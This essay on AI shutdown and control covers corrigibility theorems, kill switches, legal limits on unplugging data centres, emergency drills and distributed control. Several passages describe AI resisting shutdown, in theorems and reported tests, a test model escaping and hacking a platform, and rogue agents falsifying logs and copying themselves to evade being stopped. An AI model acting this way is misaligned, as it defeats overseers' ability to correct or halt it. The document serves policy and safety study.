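Orseau and Armstrong studied this problem in "Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016). As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarise it, the paper treats an interruption as something that forces the machine to behave differently for a while. It proves that some learning methods, known as "off-policy" methods, will still find the best behaviour for the original task, as if nobody had interfered, provided that interruptions aren't too frequent. These methods can estimate the value of the best course of action while the machine is doing something else.

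This is useful for training, because operators can step in without distorting what the machine learns. But the proof assumes that the interruption works, so it doesn't cover a machine that can disable the switch.

### Three theorems about useful machines

Thornley asks whether a machine could be both useful and easy to shut down, without assuming that it maximises a score. In Thornley's usage, a machine "prefers" one outcome to another if it behaves as though it ranked the first higher.

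According to the first theorem, a machine that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and one that prefers it pressed will try to get them to press it. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the machine plans at least one step ahead, ranks outcomes consistently, favours better odds of a better outcome, is indifferent to tampering itself, and gives up nothing by tampering.

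The second theorem suggests that useful machines will often have such a preference. For example, a machine might run for a short or a long time and discover between zero and five facts in either case. For runs of the same length, it prefers more facts to fewer. If it can rank any two outcomes or treat them as equal, each short run can tie with at most one long run. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, so at most 6 are ties, and in at least 30 the machine prefers either the short run or the long one.

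The third theorem covers cases where the machine must give something up to tamper with the button. A useful machine has to be patient enough to give up something now for a larger gain later. Suppose the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts in the next period than 50 in this one, and that an idle period before shutdown makes no difference to it. Then it would also give up 50 facts now to avoid a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101. A more patient machine will give up more to control the button.

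Designers could train the machine to dislike tampering, which would break one of the first theorem's assumptions. Thornley doubts this would be reliable. The machine might learn to avoid only the kinds of tampering it encountered in training, or its dislike might be too weak to stop it from taking an unusually good opportunity.

A more promising approach is to train a machine to have no preference between runs of different lengths, even when one achieves more. Thorstad describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained simple agents this way in small grid games. The agents chose the length of each game more or less at random and collected nearly as many coins as that length allowed. Thorstad objects that this wastes opportunities, because such an agent is as likely to choose a short game as a long one with far more coins. A power grid controller with the same indifference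 might not favor a maintenance plan that kept it running all winter.

### How worrying are the theorems?

Thorstad argues that the theorems don't show that machines would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. Thornley's first theorem describes a machine that nobody has yet asked to stop. A request to stop would give the machine new information, and an urgent one would suggest that carrying on could be disastrous. Similarly, a dog may want to eat something off the pavement but still drop it when told to. Anyone predicting a catastrophe would have to show that the machine would care very little about human wishes even after an emphatic warning.

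Another theorem, by Krakovna and Kramar (2023), implies that machines will usually avoid shutdown in some situations unlike those they trained on. It assumes that a machine is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. Thorstad finds this implausible because modern systems generalise. For example, a system that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino snake either.

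These are good reasons not to treat the theorems as forecasts of extinction. They are less reassuring about the autopilot scenario, in which people could lose control without any catastrophe. An official who wants to change an irrigation quota cannot cite an emergency, and a confident controller might treat the request as a mistake. Neth's argument applies most naturally to small corrections like this one.

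Evidence from real systems is limited. Some leading AI models have resisted shutdown in tests, but Thorstad notes that clearer instructions reduced or eliminated this behaviour.

Developers have begun to write the requirement down. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct to guide the development of its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the code requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. The code covers part of what Soares and colleagues required in 2015. It gives testers a standard to check models against, but it doesn't solve the problem of training a model to meet that standard in untested situations.

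### Many machines and many overseers

All these results concern one machine overseen by one person or by a group of people who agree. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that their two players could stand for the human race and all its AI systems, but they leave the complications of adding players to future work. Thornley assumes that all humans want the same things but acknowledges that this is false.

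A controller may have less reason to defer to people when they disagree with each other, even if none of them is mistaken. Suppose a planetary controller serves ten countries, and an action would be worth +10 to each of nine and −20 to the tenth. The total is +70, so a controller that maximised the total would do worse by deferring to the tenth country, even though that country had judged its own interests perfectly. Designers would have to decide whose refusal counts, and they can't settle that political question by making the controller uncertain about people's preferences.

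Having many machines creates a different problem. Soares and colleagues require a corrigible machine to make the machines it builds corrigible too, but this requirement doesn't cover machines built by other companies. If a port's scheduling software shut down on request, shipping companies' software might send the same cargo through another port within minutes. No single agent would be in charge of the whole process, so none could accept or refuse a request to shut it down.

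## Who could shut such a system down, and at what cost?

When no single machine can shut down a whole process, people have to stop it from outside by cutting off its power, its network connections or its permission to trade. Engineers already do this with refineries, nuclear reactors and stock markets.

### Switches that already work

A refinery's emergency shutdown system is separate from the computers that normally run the plant. It has its own sensors, and it closes valves and stops pumps when a reading crosses a limit. An operator can also trigger it with a button, so it is both a circuit breaker and a kill switch. Compressed air often holds the valves open against a spring, so the spring closes them if the air or the signal fails.

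A valve that hardly ever moves can seize without anyone noticing. Suppose this happens once in 50 years on average. If engineers test the valve every year and repair any fault, it will be stuck about 1% of the time. If they test it every five years, that rises to about 5%. If nobody tests it for 20 years, there is a one-in-three chance that it will have seized by then.

A reactor's emergency shutdown, called a scram, works in a similar way. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. When the protection system or an operator cuts the current, the rods fall in and stop the chain reaction within seconds. But the fuel keeps producing heat, at first 6 or 7% of the reactor's full output and about 1% after an hour, so the cooling has to continue. At Fukushima in 2011, the three running reactors shut down correctly after the earthquake. The tsunami then knocked out the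 backup power for their cooling, and all three cores melted.

US stock exchanges pause all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, pause again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. They used the 7% pause four times in March 2020. A pause causes little disruption because the companies behind the shares keep operating, but badly chosen limits can do harm. In January 2016 China introduced a pause at 5% and a full stop at 7%, and traders rushed to sell before the market closed. The market hit both limits on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator withdrew the rule.

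Trading firms need their own off switches. In 2012 faulty software at the US firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders. Staff took about 45 minutes to stop it, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Since 2018, EU rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders on every exchange at once, and to know which algorithm sent each order. Cancelling orders doesn't undo completed trades, so a firm in Knight's position would still have to sell what it had bought by mistake.

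| Switch | What it stops | State afterwards | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinery shutdown | One plant | Valves closed, pumps off | Regular tests of sensors and valves |
| Reactor scram | One reactor | Safe while cooling continues | Operators time the fall of the rods after refuelling |
| Market-wide pause | US share trading | Companies carry on working | Exchanges and large firms rehearse together |
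| Cancelling all orders | One firm's orders | Past trades remain | Firms review their controls yearly |
| A switch for the world's automated systems | Nobody has a full list | Food, power and medical care at risk | Nobody could stop everything as a test |

These switches work because engineers know what they are stopping, can leave it in a fairly safe state, and test the switch regularly. A global system would lack all three advantages, though governments could learn more about what they would need to stop. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) judge that authorities could already track shipments of AI chips and inspect data centres, but that chips that report their own location don't yet have a working prototype. A register of data centres would still leave out the ordinary computers that run ports, pumps and payrolls.

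Ensuring that a system can be stopped safely is harder. A refinery can stand idle for a month, but a city needs water every day. A system that cooled the planet by releasing sulphur could not safely stop suddenly after decades of use, because the warming it had masked would return rapidly, an effect called termination shock.

### Where could someone cut an AI system off?

In November 2026 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *AI Kill Switches*, a guide for policymakers by Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and several colleagues. It describes points of intervention, from chips and data centres to software and communications. Each has an owner who is technically able to act, and who may not be the company that built the AI.

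An intervention at any of these points can be narrow or broad. A data centre operator could disconnect one chip or the whole building, and a network company could block one address or thousands. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, blocking that user may be enough. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may require several broader measures at once, which would disrupt more of the services other people use.

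Before giving an order, officials would have to work out where the incident is coming from, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention, and how to check that it worked. This is difficult for one escaped agent. It would be harder if software at 30 shipping companies kept sending cargo to a port that couldn't handle it, because each program would be working as intended and there would be no rogue system to find. The least disruptive remedy might be for the port to refuse new bookings, which doesn't require an AI kill switch.

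Stopping a single known system is comparatively easy. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND calls a local cut-off "probably technically trivial", since somebody can unplug a cable, but describes a worldwide one as almost impossible.

### Six chances to stop a rogue agent

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), puts the options for stopping an out-of-control AI in order. Cutting off the electricity comes last because it is the costliest and least precise.

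| Step | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect the problem | Developer or company using the AI | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Disconnect it and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud company | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other companies' machines |
| 4 | Shut down the building | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
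| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet and data centre companies | They miss one connection |
| 6 | Cut off grid electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power, or computers abroad |

If each of the first five steps failed one time in ten, independently of the others, all five would fail together once in 100,000 cases. But an AI that feeds its operators false records can defeat several steps at once, because nobody learns that they need to act. If such deception defeated all five steps in one case in a hundred, that would be a thousand times as likely as five independent failures.

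To illustrate the problem, the paper describes a mid-sized firm that adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it as an agent on rented machines. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments from them. The original developer has no control over the adapted version, and the firm doesn't notice because the logs are false.

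Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) finds that in such a case, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut off the power fast enough. The rules for the US grid don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, or for a building whose computers are harming people thousands of miles away. A court could eventually order a disconnection, but the agent might copy itself elsewhere in the meantime.

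Cutting the grid connection might not stop the machines. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid supply and kept running on backup power. Suppose officials need one day to find the right building and two more to get a court order, and the building has two days of backup fuel. The agent would keep running for five days after the first alarm, even if the utility cut the power as soon as it received the order.

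Officials would also have many places to search. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so a rogue agent could run at many sites too small to have trained it.

The legal finding matters most for moderately severe incidents. The paper accepts that officials might quickly disregard the law if civilisation were threatened. Some agents may also be able to move to new machines before anyone could issue an order, in which case cutting the power would probably achieve little. For other incidents, Congress could fix much of the problem by letting officials order a data centre to shut down its generators as well as its grid supply, though officials would still have to find the right building.

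### Last resorts and rehearsals

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assesses three measures that the United States might attempt alone and at short notice against an AI that had already spread around the world. One is to damage electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions high above the Earth. Nobody can predict how well this would work, because buildings and equipment vary in how well they are shielded. It would also wreck infrastructure that people need and could start a nuclear war.

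Another option is to shut down the internet. This would be very hard in practice because the network has so many alternative routes, and even an incomplete shutdown would disrupt essential services. The third is to release a specialised AI to hunt the rogue one or compete with it for computing resources. This would do less damage if it worked, but the idea is speculative and people might lose control of the second AI too.

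Vermeer concludes that none of these measures is likely to be reliable, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning together before a crisis. The measures are even less suitable for the unplanned form of the autopilot scenario, in which people depend on the systems for food and need to redirect them rather than destroy them.

RAND has also rehearsed such a crisis in four exercises that began in spring 2025, which *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes. Participants, who included current and former US officials, played the president's senior security advisers. They first learned of a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread worldwide.

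Participants wanted to shut down the affected machines but doubted that the government could do so on a large scale. They didn't know which machines were most vulnerable, which infrastructure to disconnect first, or how their emergency measures would affect the economy. The best response also depended on who was to blame. They wanted to prepare for a military confrontation if China had attacked, and to get China's help to lock down networks if an AI had, but they could not do both.

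They did identify some measures worth taking whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. They also wanted manual backups, secure communications and a detailed plan written in advance. These were two-hour exercises built on a fictional scenario, so they are better evidence of what officials believe they lack than of what government agencies can do. But the programme is fairly large, and Girven, who also writes about the project, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year.

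European officials had similar difficulties. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France about a fictional AI model that criminals were using for cyberattacks (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). Participants had no agreed threshold for declaring a crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing. They were also reluctant to act against the model's developer because, in the scenario, their own government had funded it. Negotiations with other countries were too slow to help.

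### Automatic or deliberate?

A threshold agreed in advance could trigger a shutdown automatically or prompt officials to consider one. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents and escalating measures for an AI that is working against people. Circuit breakers separate the systems quickly and are easy to reset. With escalating measures, someone has to authorise each step, and officials keep it in place until they have verified that it is safe to relax. Otherwise the AI might hide a copy of itself and start again when the restrictions end.

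Gruetzemacher also divides the measures into three classes by severity. The mildest affect at most one data centre. The second class includes shutting down groups of data centres, parts of the internet or fleets of robots, and the most severe includes shutting down power and industrial production. As a rule of thumb, officials should use a measure only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the measure would cause.

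False alarms are the main reason not to automate the severe measures. Suppose a detector raises a false alarm once every ten years. If each false alarm pauses a single data centre at a cost of $1 million, the average cost is $100,000 a year, which is a small amount to pay for the protection. Blacking out a country each time, at a cost of $2 billion, would average $200 million a year, and people may die.

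The distinction is useful, but it suits sudden accidents better than slow ones. Gruetzemacher counts gradual disempowerment as accidental and so assigns it to circuit breakers, but nothing trips a breaker when a hospital loses its last pharmacist who can check doses by hand. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the distinction needs more work.

### The proposals of 2026

According to SiliconANGLE's *Lawmakers call for a ‘kill switch’ after rogue AI causes alarm* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that a model it was testing had escaped its controlled environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Two days later, US lawmakers were preparing a bill that would let the government order emergency shutdowns of dangerous models.

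| Proposal | Main content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu–Moran) | Developers of advanced AI must be able to slow, suspend or shut down their products | In committee in mid-September |
| US Senate bill S. 5417 | An AI kill switch requirement | Still a proposal in November |
| Bill from Representative Kean | An AI kill switch requirement | Still a proposal in November |
| California executive order | Faster independent oversight and work towards a kill switch | Governor Newsom issued it on 18 September |
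| Calls for a kill switch in Britain | A national switch | The government rejected them in September |

In September Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, also suggested making kill switches mandatory. The British government was unconvinced. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) takes its title from a warning that AI built in the United States would overwhelm Britain anyway.

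Critics of the American proposals disagree about what is missing. Colgan and colleagues think policymakers have concentrated on who should decide to stop an AI and neglected how anyone would carry out the decision. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) finds that even who should decide is unsettled, as are what the switch would turn off and when its use would be justified. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) argues that self-serving hype about the Hugging Face breach is pushing regulators towards the wrong remedies.

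A legal duty to have a switch also doesn't make anyone willing to use it. Vermeer told Hall that companies have incentives not to, because a shutdown disrupts their business and helps their competitors. Robodebt showed that people can have every means of stopping a system and still let it run. Letting the government order a shutdown would deal with a company's reluctance, but the government may hesitate for its own reasons, as officials did in the European exercises.

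### Could the switch itself be dangerous?

A government could use the power to shut down AI against its opponents. Ibrahim (2026), in *'AI Kill Switch' Act won't stop rogue AI*, objects that the US bill would give the government sweeping power and seriously harm competition and security. Internet shutdowns support the worry about abuse. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 deliberate shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, many of them during protests, conflicts or elections. If newspapers, aid groups and opposition parties come to rely on AI, a government could also silence them by switching it off.

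Lawmakers could require a second official to approve each shutdown order, set a time limit on the order and let a court review it soon afterwards. Waiting for a second approval would delay the shutdown, so court review afterwards is probably the better protection in an emergency that unfolds within minutes.

An attacker could also take over a kill switch. In the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), the lawyers Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen warn that a compulsory kill switch would create new risks for critical infrastructure. They favor rigorous testing, secure design and resilience instead.

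The danger depends partly on how the switch works. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that every chip in a data centre could require a message from the authorities each minute and stop if none arrived. A rogue system couldn't keep running just by blocking a shutdown command. But an attacker could halt the chips by blocking the messages, and ordinary faults could halt them too. Each chip would need 525,600 messages a year, so if one in a million went missing, the average chip would stop about once every two years.

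Engineers could let a chip miss several messages before it stopped. Isolated faults then wouldn't stop it, but a long network failure still would. A similar shutdown rule made Facebook's 2021 outage worse, and a worldwide rule could turn a single network's failure into a much larger one.

### Copies abroad

A shutdown in one country leaves copies in other countries running. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest to stop. In the second half of the European exercises, a rival developer released an open-weight model as capable as the original, and officials lost most of the influence they had gained by dealing with a single company. Barnett and colleagues warn that the spread of powerful models could make them impossible to control.

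This is a strong objection to relying on a national switch to stop a hostile superintelligence, but it is less persuasive when the problem is a dependable service that has started to go wrong. Britain can't switch off a data centre in Virginia, but it can order its own hospitals, banks and power companies to disconnect from the model running there. The copies would survive, but they would no longer control anything in Britain. Whether the country could cope with the disconnection depends on what its hospitals and banks would use instead.

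### What would a shutdown cost?

Nobody has switched off AI across a whole economy, so the best available guide to what that would cost is the cost of losing the computers, cloud services and electricity an economy depends on.

| Event or scenario | What stopped | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty CrowdStrike security update, 2024 | About 8.5 million Windows computers | $5.4 billion for the largest US companies |
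| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Electricity, for most of a day in many places | €1.6 billion in Spain |
| Texas winter storm, 2021 | Electricity in more than 4.5 million homes, for days in some | $80 billion to $130 billion |
| Loss of a leading US cloud company for 3 to 6 days | Its customers' online services | $7 billion to $15 billion |

The first figure comes from the risk analysis firm Parametrix and excludes Microsoft, the second comes from the Spanish employers' federation, and the third comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. The last comes from a 2018 scenario by the insurance market Lloyd's and is probably too low now, because companies have moved much more of their work to the cloud since then.

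The cost of a shutdown depends heavily on how long it lasts and the conditions at the time. The Iberian blackout cost about €33 per person in Spain, while the Texas storm cost roughly $2,800 to $4,500 per person in the state. That is around 100 times as much, though the outages lasted only several times as long. Texans lost their heating in freezing weather, pipes burst, and officials attributed 246 deaths to the storm. Some of that damage would have happened even with the power on, but the comparison suggests that a shutdown's harm can grow much faster than its length.

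These costs affect how sure officials need to be before they act. A shutdown is worthwhile on average if:

chance the danger is real × chance the shutdown works × harm it would prevent > cost of the shutdown

Suppose an AI might cause $100 billion of damage, and shutting it down would cost $10 billion. The table shows how sure officials would need to be that the danger is real to justify a shutdown.

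| Situation | Cost of shutdown | Chance it works | Certainty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One known system | $10 billion | 100% | 10% |
| Copies may survive elsewhere | $10 billion | 50% | 20% |
| Copies may survive, but good fallbacks exist | $2 billion | 50% | 4% |

Good fallbacks would let officials act earlier, on a much weaker suspicion. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if they are confident that society can survive it. Dependence on AI has the opposite effect. If the cost rose to $60 billion and the chance of success stayed at 50%, a shutdown would not be worthwhile even if officials were certain of the danger.

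The same figures can help a country decide whether to build a switch at all. Suppose a real danger arises once a century and the switch works half the time. It would then save $50 billion on average at a cost of $10 billion, a net gain of $40 billion a century, or $400 million a year. If governments or attackers misused the switch once a decade, at $10 billion each time, the misuse would cost $1 billion a year, and the country would be better off without the switch. If stricter controls reduced misuse to once in 50 years, that cost would fall to $200 million a year, and the switch would be worth having. These numbers are invented, but the result depends heavily on how often the switch would be misused, so people who agree about the danger of AI can reasonably disagree about kill switches.

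### Fallbacks and drills

Governments could reduce the harm from a shutdown by deciding in advance what to switch off first, as grid operators do. A country short of safe computing power could suspend AI for advertising and entertainment, then for office work, and keep it running in hospitals and power control rooms for as long as possible. They would need a list of which services depend on which systems, and companies would have to keep that list up to date.

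Essential services need another way to operate. For a hospital, this might mean paper records, a local computer that works without the internet, and staff who can calculate doses. For a supermarket chain, it might mean keeping ten days' food in its warehouses instead of two. Gruetzemacher prioritizes food, medicines and electricity, and considers food the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. He writes that no government has acted on that research.

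*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) also recommends that AI developers prepare rapid and flexible ways to contain their systems. If a company can isolate one faulty agent within a minute, others don't have to choose between leaving a dangerous system running and causing a blackout.

Fallbacks need testing for the same reason as refinery valves. Suppose automation saves a hospital €30 million a year, and the hospital works without AI for one day each month. If the only loss is the savings on those 12 days, the drills cost about €1 million a year. They would soon reveal problems such as a missing form or a door that opens only with an online password. But the drills would cover only about 3% of the year, so staff would probably need extra practice at difficult skills.

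Hospitals should hold their first drills without the AI on quiet days and keep it available in case a patient is in danger, since a badly run drill could hurt someone. Drills also require spare staff, and automation often saves money by cutting those staff, so drills are easy to drop from a budget. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, tries to address this by treating resilience as part of a country's competitive strategy, not only as a cost.

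A country could rotate the drills so that one region at a time went without AI. This would be much safer than stopping everything at once, but it would test less, because a region in a drill can get doctors, food and electricity from neighbours that would be short of them in a national shutdown. Planners could make the drills more realistic by forbidding some of this help and by adding up what all the regions would need at once.

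Drills could also provide a warning of gradual disempowerment, which otherwise comes without one. Regulators could set a minimum in advance, such as the share of normal services that a hospital or water company must be able to provide by hand. If a drill showed that an organization had fallen below the minimum, it would have to stop automating that work until it passed another drill. Regulators would then find out that a skill was being lost while there were still people who could teach it.

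## Does spreading control among many systems keep people in charge?

A region can hold a drill in running without AI only if it can disconnect its own systems and leave everyone else's running. Distributed control could make this possible everywhere by dividing control among many separate systems or owners, with no single centre. People could correct or switch off one part while the others carried on, but nobody may be able to stop the whole system.

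### The case for many centres

If one controller ran the water supply of 50 cities, a faulty update, a hacker or a corrupt official could cut off all 50. If each city had its own controller, an attacker would have to break into 50 different systems to do the same, and a would-be dictator would have to win over 50 water companies. A city whose controller failed could borrow engineers and tankers from the others. People could also compare results and copy the city whose pipes leak least.

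Engineers already design parts of some power grids to separate and run by themselves, which they call islanding. Each island needs its own generators and controller, and a switch that disconnects it when the main grid fails. When Hurricane Sandy blacked out much of New Jersey in 2012, Princeton University disconnected from the grid and ran its campus on its own gas turbine.

Running systems independently costs more money because each needs its own spare capacity. Suppose four regions each have a largest power station of 1,000 megawatts. If the regions share a grid, 1,000 megawatts of spare capacity can cover the loss of any one station. If they run separate grids, they need 1,000 megawatts each, or 4,000 in total. A separate grid also gets less outside help. Texas has few connections to neighbouring grids, so it could import little power during the 2021 storm, whereas Spain and Portugal could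 draw power from their neighbours after their blackout.

A moderate amount of connection between systems may be safest. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) found, in a model based on two linked power grids, that adding some links cut the chance of a large cascade in one grid by 70%, because the other grid could absorb extra load. Adding too many links raised the risk again, because failures could spread from the other grid.

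The political economist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, gathered much of the evidence that government with many centres can work. In the 1970s, reformers wanted to merge the many small police departments of American cities. Ostrom and her colleagues compared departments that served similar neighbourhoods and found no case in which a large centralised one performed better overall. Cities did better, however, with only a few crime laboratories and radio services. In a later study of 229 irrigation systems in Nepal, those run by farmers tended to produce more rice, distribute water more fairly and stay in better repair than those run by the government.

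Ostrom did not think decentralisation always works. The Nepalese farmers met every year, wrote their own rules, appointed monitors and punished people who took too much water. In laboratory experiments on sharing a resource, groups that could talk and chose their own system of fines earned about 90% of the best possible return after paying the fines, far more than groups that could not communicate.

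These findings support distributed control by people, but they may not apply to distributed control by machines. Software might work out an agreement between two cities on sharing a river faster than their councils could. But if residents no longer took part in the monitoring and bargaining, they would lose what seems to have made Ostrom's cases succeed.

### The case against

In a production web of automated companies, a company that switched off its software would lose its business to the others. Stopping the whole web would require every company to cooperate. If there were 100 companies, and each was 99% likely to comply independently of the others, the chance that all of them would stop is about 37%.

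For this reason, some plans for controlling AI would spread it less widely. One measure that Barnett and colleagues describe is gathering AI chips into a few registered data centres, where governments could find and inspect them. That would make a dangerous system easier to stop, but it would also give whoever controlled the data centres a great deal of power.

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that some systems need central and local control at the same time. His book "Normal Accidents" (1984) describes two properties that make a system dangerous. In a *complex* system, small failures can combine in ways nobody expected. A *tightly coupled* system has little slack, so one failure quickly leads to the next. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a department can find a substitute for an absent teacher. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple.

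In *Accidents, Normal*, a later summary of the theory, Perrow explains that the two properties require conflicting kinds of control. Tight coupling requires central command, because events move fast and only the people at the top can see the whole system. Complexity requires local discretion, because only the people closest to the equipment can make sense of a strange combination of small faults. Perrow considered it difficult, perhaps impossible, to organise a system both ways at once.

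Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Four failures occurred together, and operators could have handled any one of them easily. The instruments gave misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training. About two hours later, someone who had just arrived recognised the problem and probably saved the rest of the core.

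In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) call this view too pessimistic, because designers can often make a system simpler or add slack. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, limits how they interact and keeps aircraft well apart, so controllers have time to correct a mistake. In *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity*, Perrow (1999) came to recommend a similar approach, splitting systems into units and monitoring the links between them, even though this is less efficient.

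Local discretion can be dangerous when there is no slack. Dulac and colleagues cite the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable. Each decision could look reasonable to the person who made it, but these people didn't know how their choices would combine.

So Perrow's dilemma is partly a matter of choice. Engineers can add slack to a system, but that slack costs money every day and may be useful only once in ten years. A company under pressure from competitors has good reason to remove it.

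### When two networks depend on each other

Power grids and communication networks depend on each other. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009, published in *Nature* in 2010), Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues modelled how failures can spread between two such networks.

Each power station is paired with one computer. A station or computer works only if its partner works and it still belongs to the largest connected group in its own network.

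Suppose each node has four links on average, and 45% of the power stations fail at random. Some of the others lose their connection to the main group, leaving 46% of stations working. The computers paired with the failed stations fail too, which breaks up the communication network and leaves 35% of computers working. More stations then fail, and the share still working falls to 28%, 21%, 11% and finally zero as the damage passes back and forth between the two networks. If the power stations hadn't depended on computers, 46% of them would have kept working.

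A single random network breaks into disconnected pieces when the share of surviving nodes drops to 1 divided by the average number of links per node, or 25% with four links. For two interdependent networks, the threshold is 2.4554 divided by that average, or about 61% with four links. These figures come from the paper's equations.

| Nodes that fail at first | Still working, one network | Still working, two interdependent networks |
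|---|---|---|
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

The single network declines gradually, so its operators would see it getting weaker. The pair still has about 31% of its nodes working at the threshold, then collapses completely. A 40% loss would bring down the pair, and operators who had coped with a 38% loss might reasonably not expect that.

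The model relies on strong assumptions. Its networks are extremely large, their links are random, and distance doesn't matter. Every node depends completely on exactly one partner, with no battery or manual control, and nobody repairs anything during the cascade. In the model, the connection between the networks can only spread failures, whereas real operators use communications to prevent them.

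Later work changed several of these assumptions. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, let some nodes work independently. If every computer needs a power station but fewer than about 21% of stations need a computer, the networks decline gradually instead of collapsing at once. But *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) reports that when the nodes form a grid with links only to their neighbours, any dependence between the networks makes the collapse abrupt. Physicists have since produced such a collapse in layers of superconducting material, according to the review *Multilayer network science* (2025), though this does not show that power grids would behave the same way.

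*Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) is the most useful test for infrastructure. It simulated electricity flowing through a 2,383-node model of the Polish grid, with a control centre that could detect overloaded lines and reduce supply or demand in time. When 5% of the nodes failed, more connection to the communication network made the grid more robust, even if power cuts could disable some of the communications. More connection did harm only in the version of the model where a node that lost its communications immediately lost its power too.

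So the danger of relying on a network depends heavily on what a machine does when it loses contact. A power station that keeps running under local control can benefit from the network without needing it. Facebook's servers did the opposite in the 2021 outage, withdrawing from the internet when they lost contact.

### Rules that nobody can change

Smart contracts run on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain without a central operator. Developers can write a smart contract that no one, including themselves, can change. Such contracts are the best real-world test of what happens when people deliberately remove the human override.

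In 2016, investors put about $150 million worth of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, into an automated investment fund called The DAO. Its code mistakenly paid investors before reducing their balances. Someone with a balance of 10 ether could withdraw 10, request another 10 before the code had recorded the first payment, and repeat this. On 17 June an attacker used this mistake to take about 3.6 million ether, then worth around $50 million.

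Nobody had the authority to reverse the theft. But The DAO's rules kept the attacker from spending the ether for several weeks, which gave people time to respond. Ethereum's developers wrote new software that would move the ether into a contract for refunds. The plan could work only if the people who ran Ethereum's computers chose to install the software, and on 20 July most of them did. A minority refused because they thought the code should be final. Their version of the transaction record, in which the theft was never reversed, continues as Ethereum Classic.

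People could therefore override the system by mass agreement, but they have rarely done so. In November 2017 a user accidentally disabled code that hundreds of digital wallets relied on, freezing about 514,000 ether. Ethereum's users debated another rescue but never carried it out. Getting thousands of people to agree may work after a spectacular theft, but it is a poor way to correct ordinary mistakes.

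Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that hides where ether came from, showed how little a government can do to stop such code. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on it in August 2022, saying that people had used it to launder more than $7 billion. Many businesses stopped dealing with it, but the contracts kept running. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its power to block property, because contracts that nobody could own, alter or switch off were not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

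Courts could still punish the developers. A Dutch court convicted one of money laundering in 2024, and a US jury convicted another in 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Such cases may discourage people from publishing unstoppable programs, but they can't stop one that already exists.

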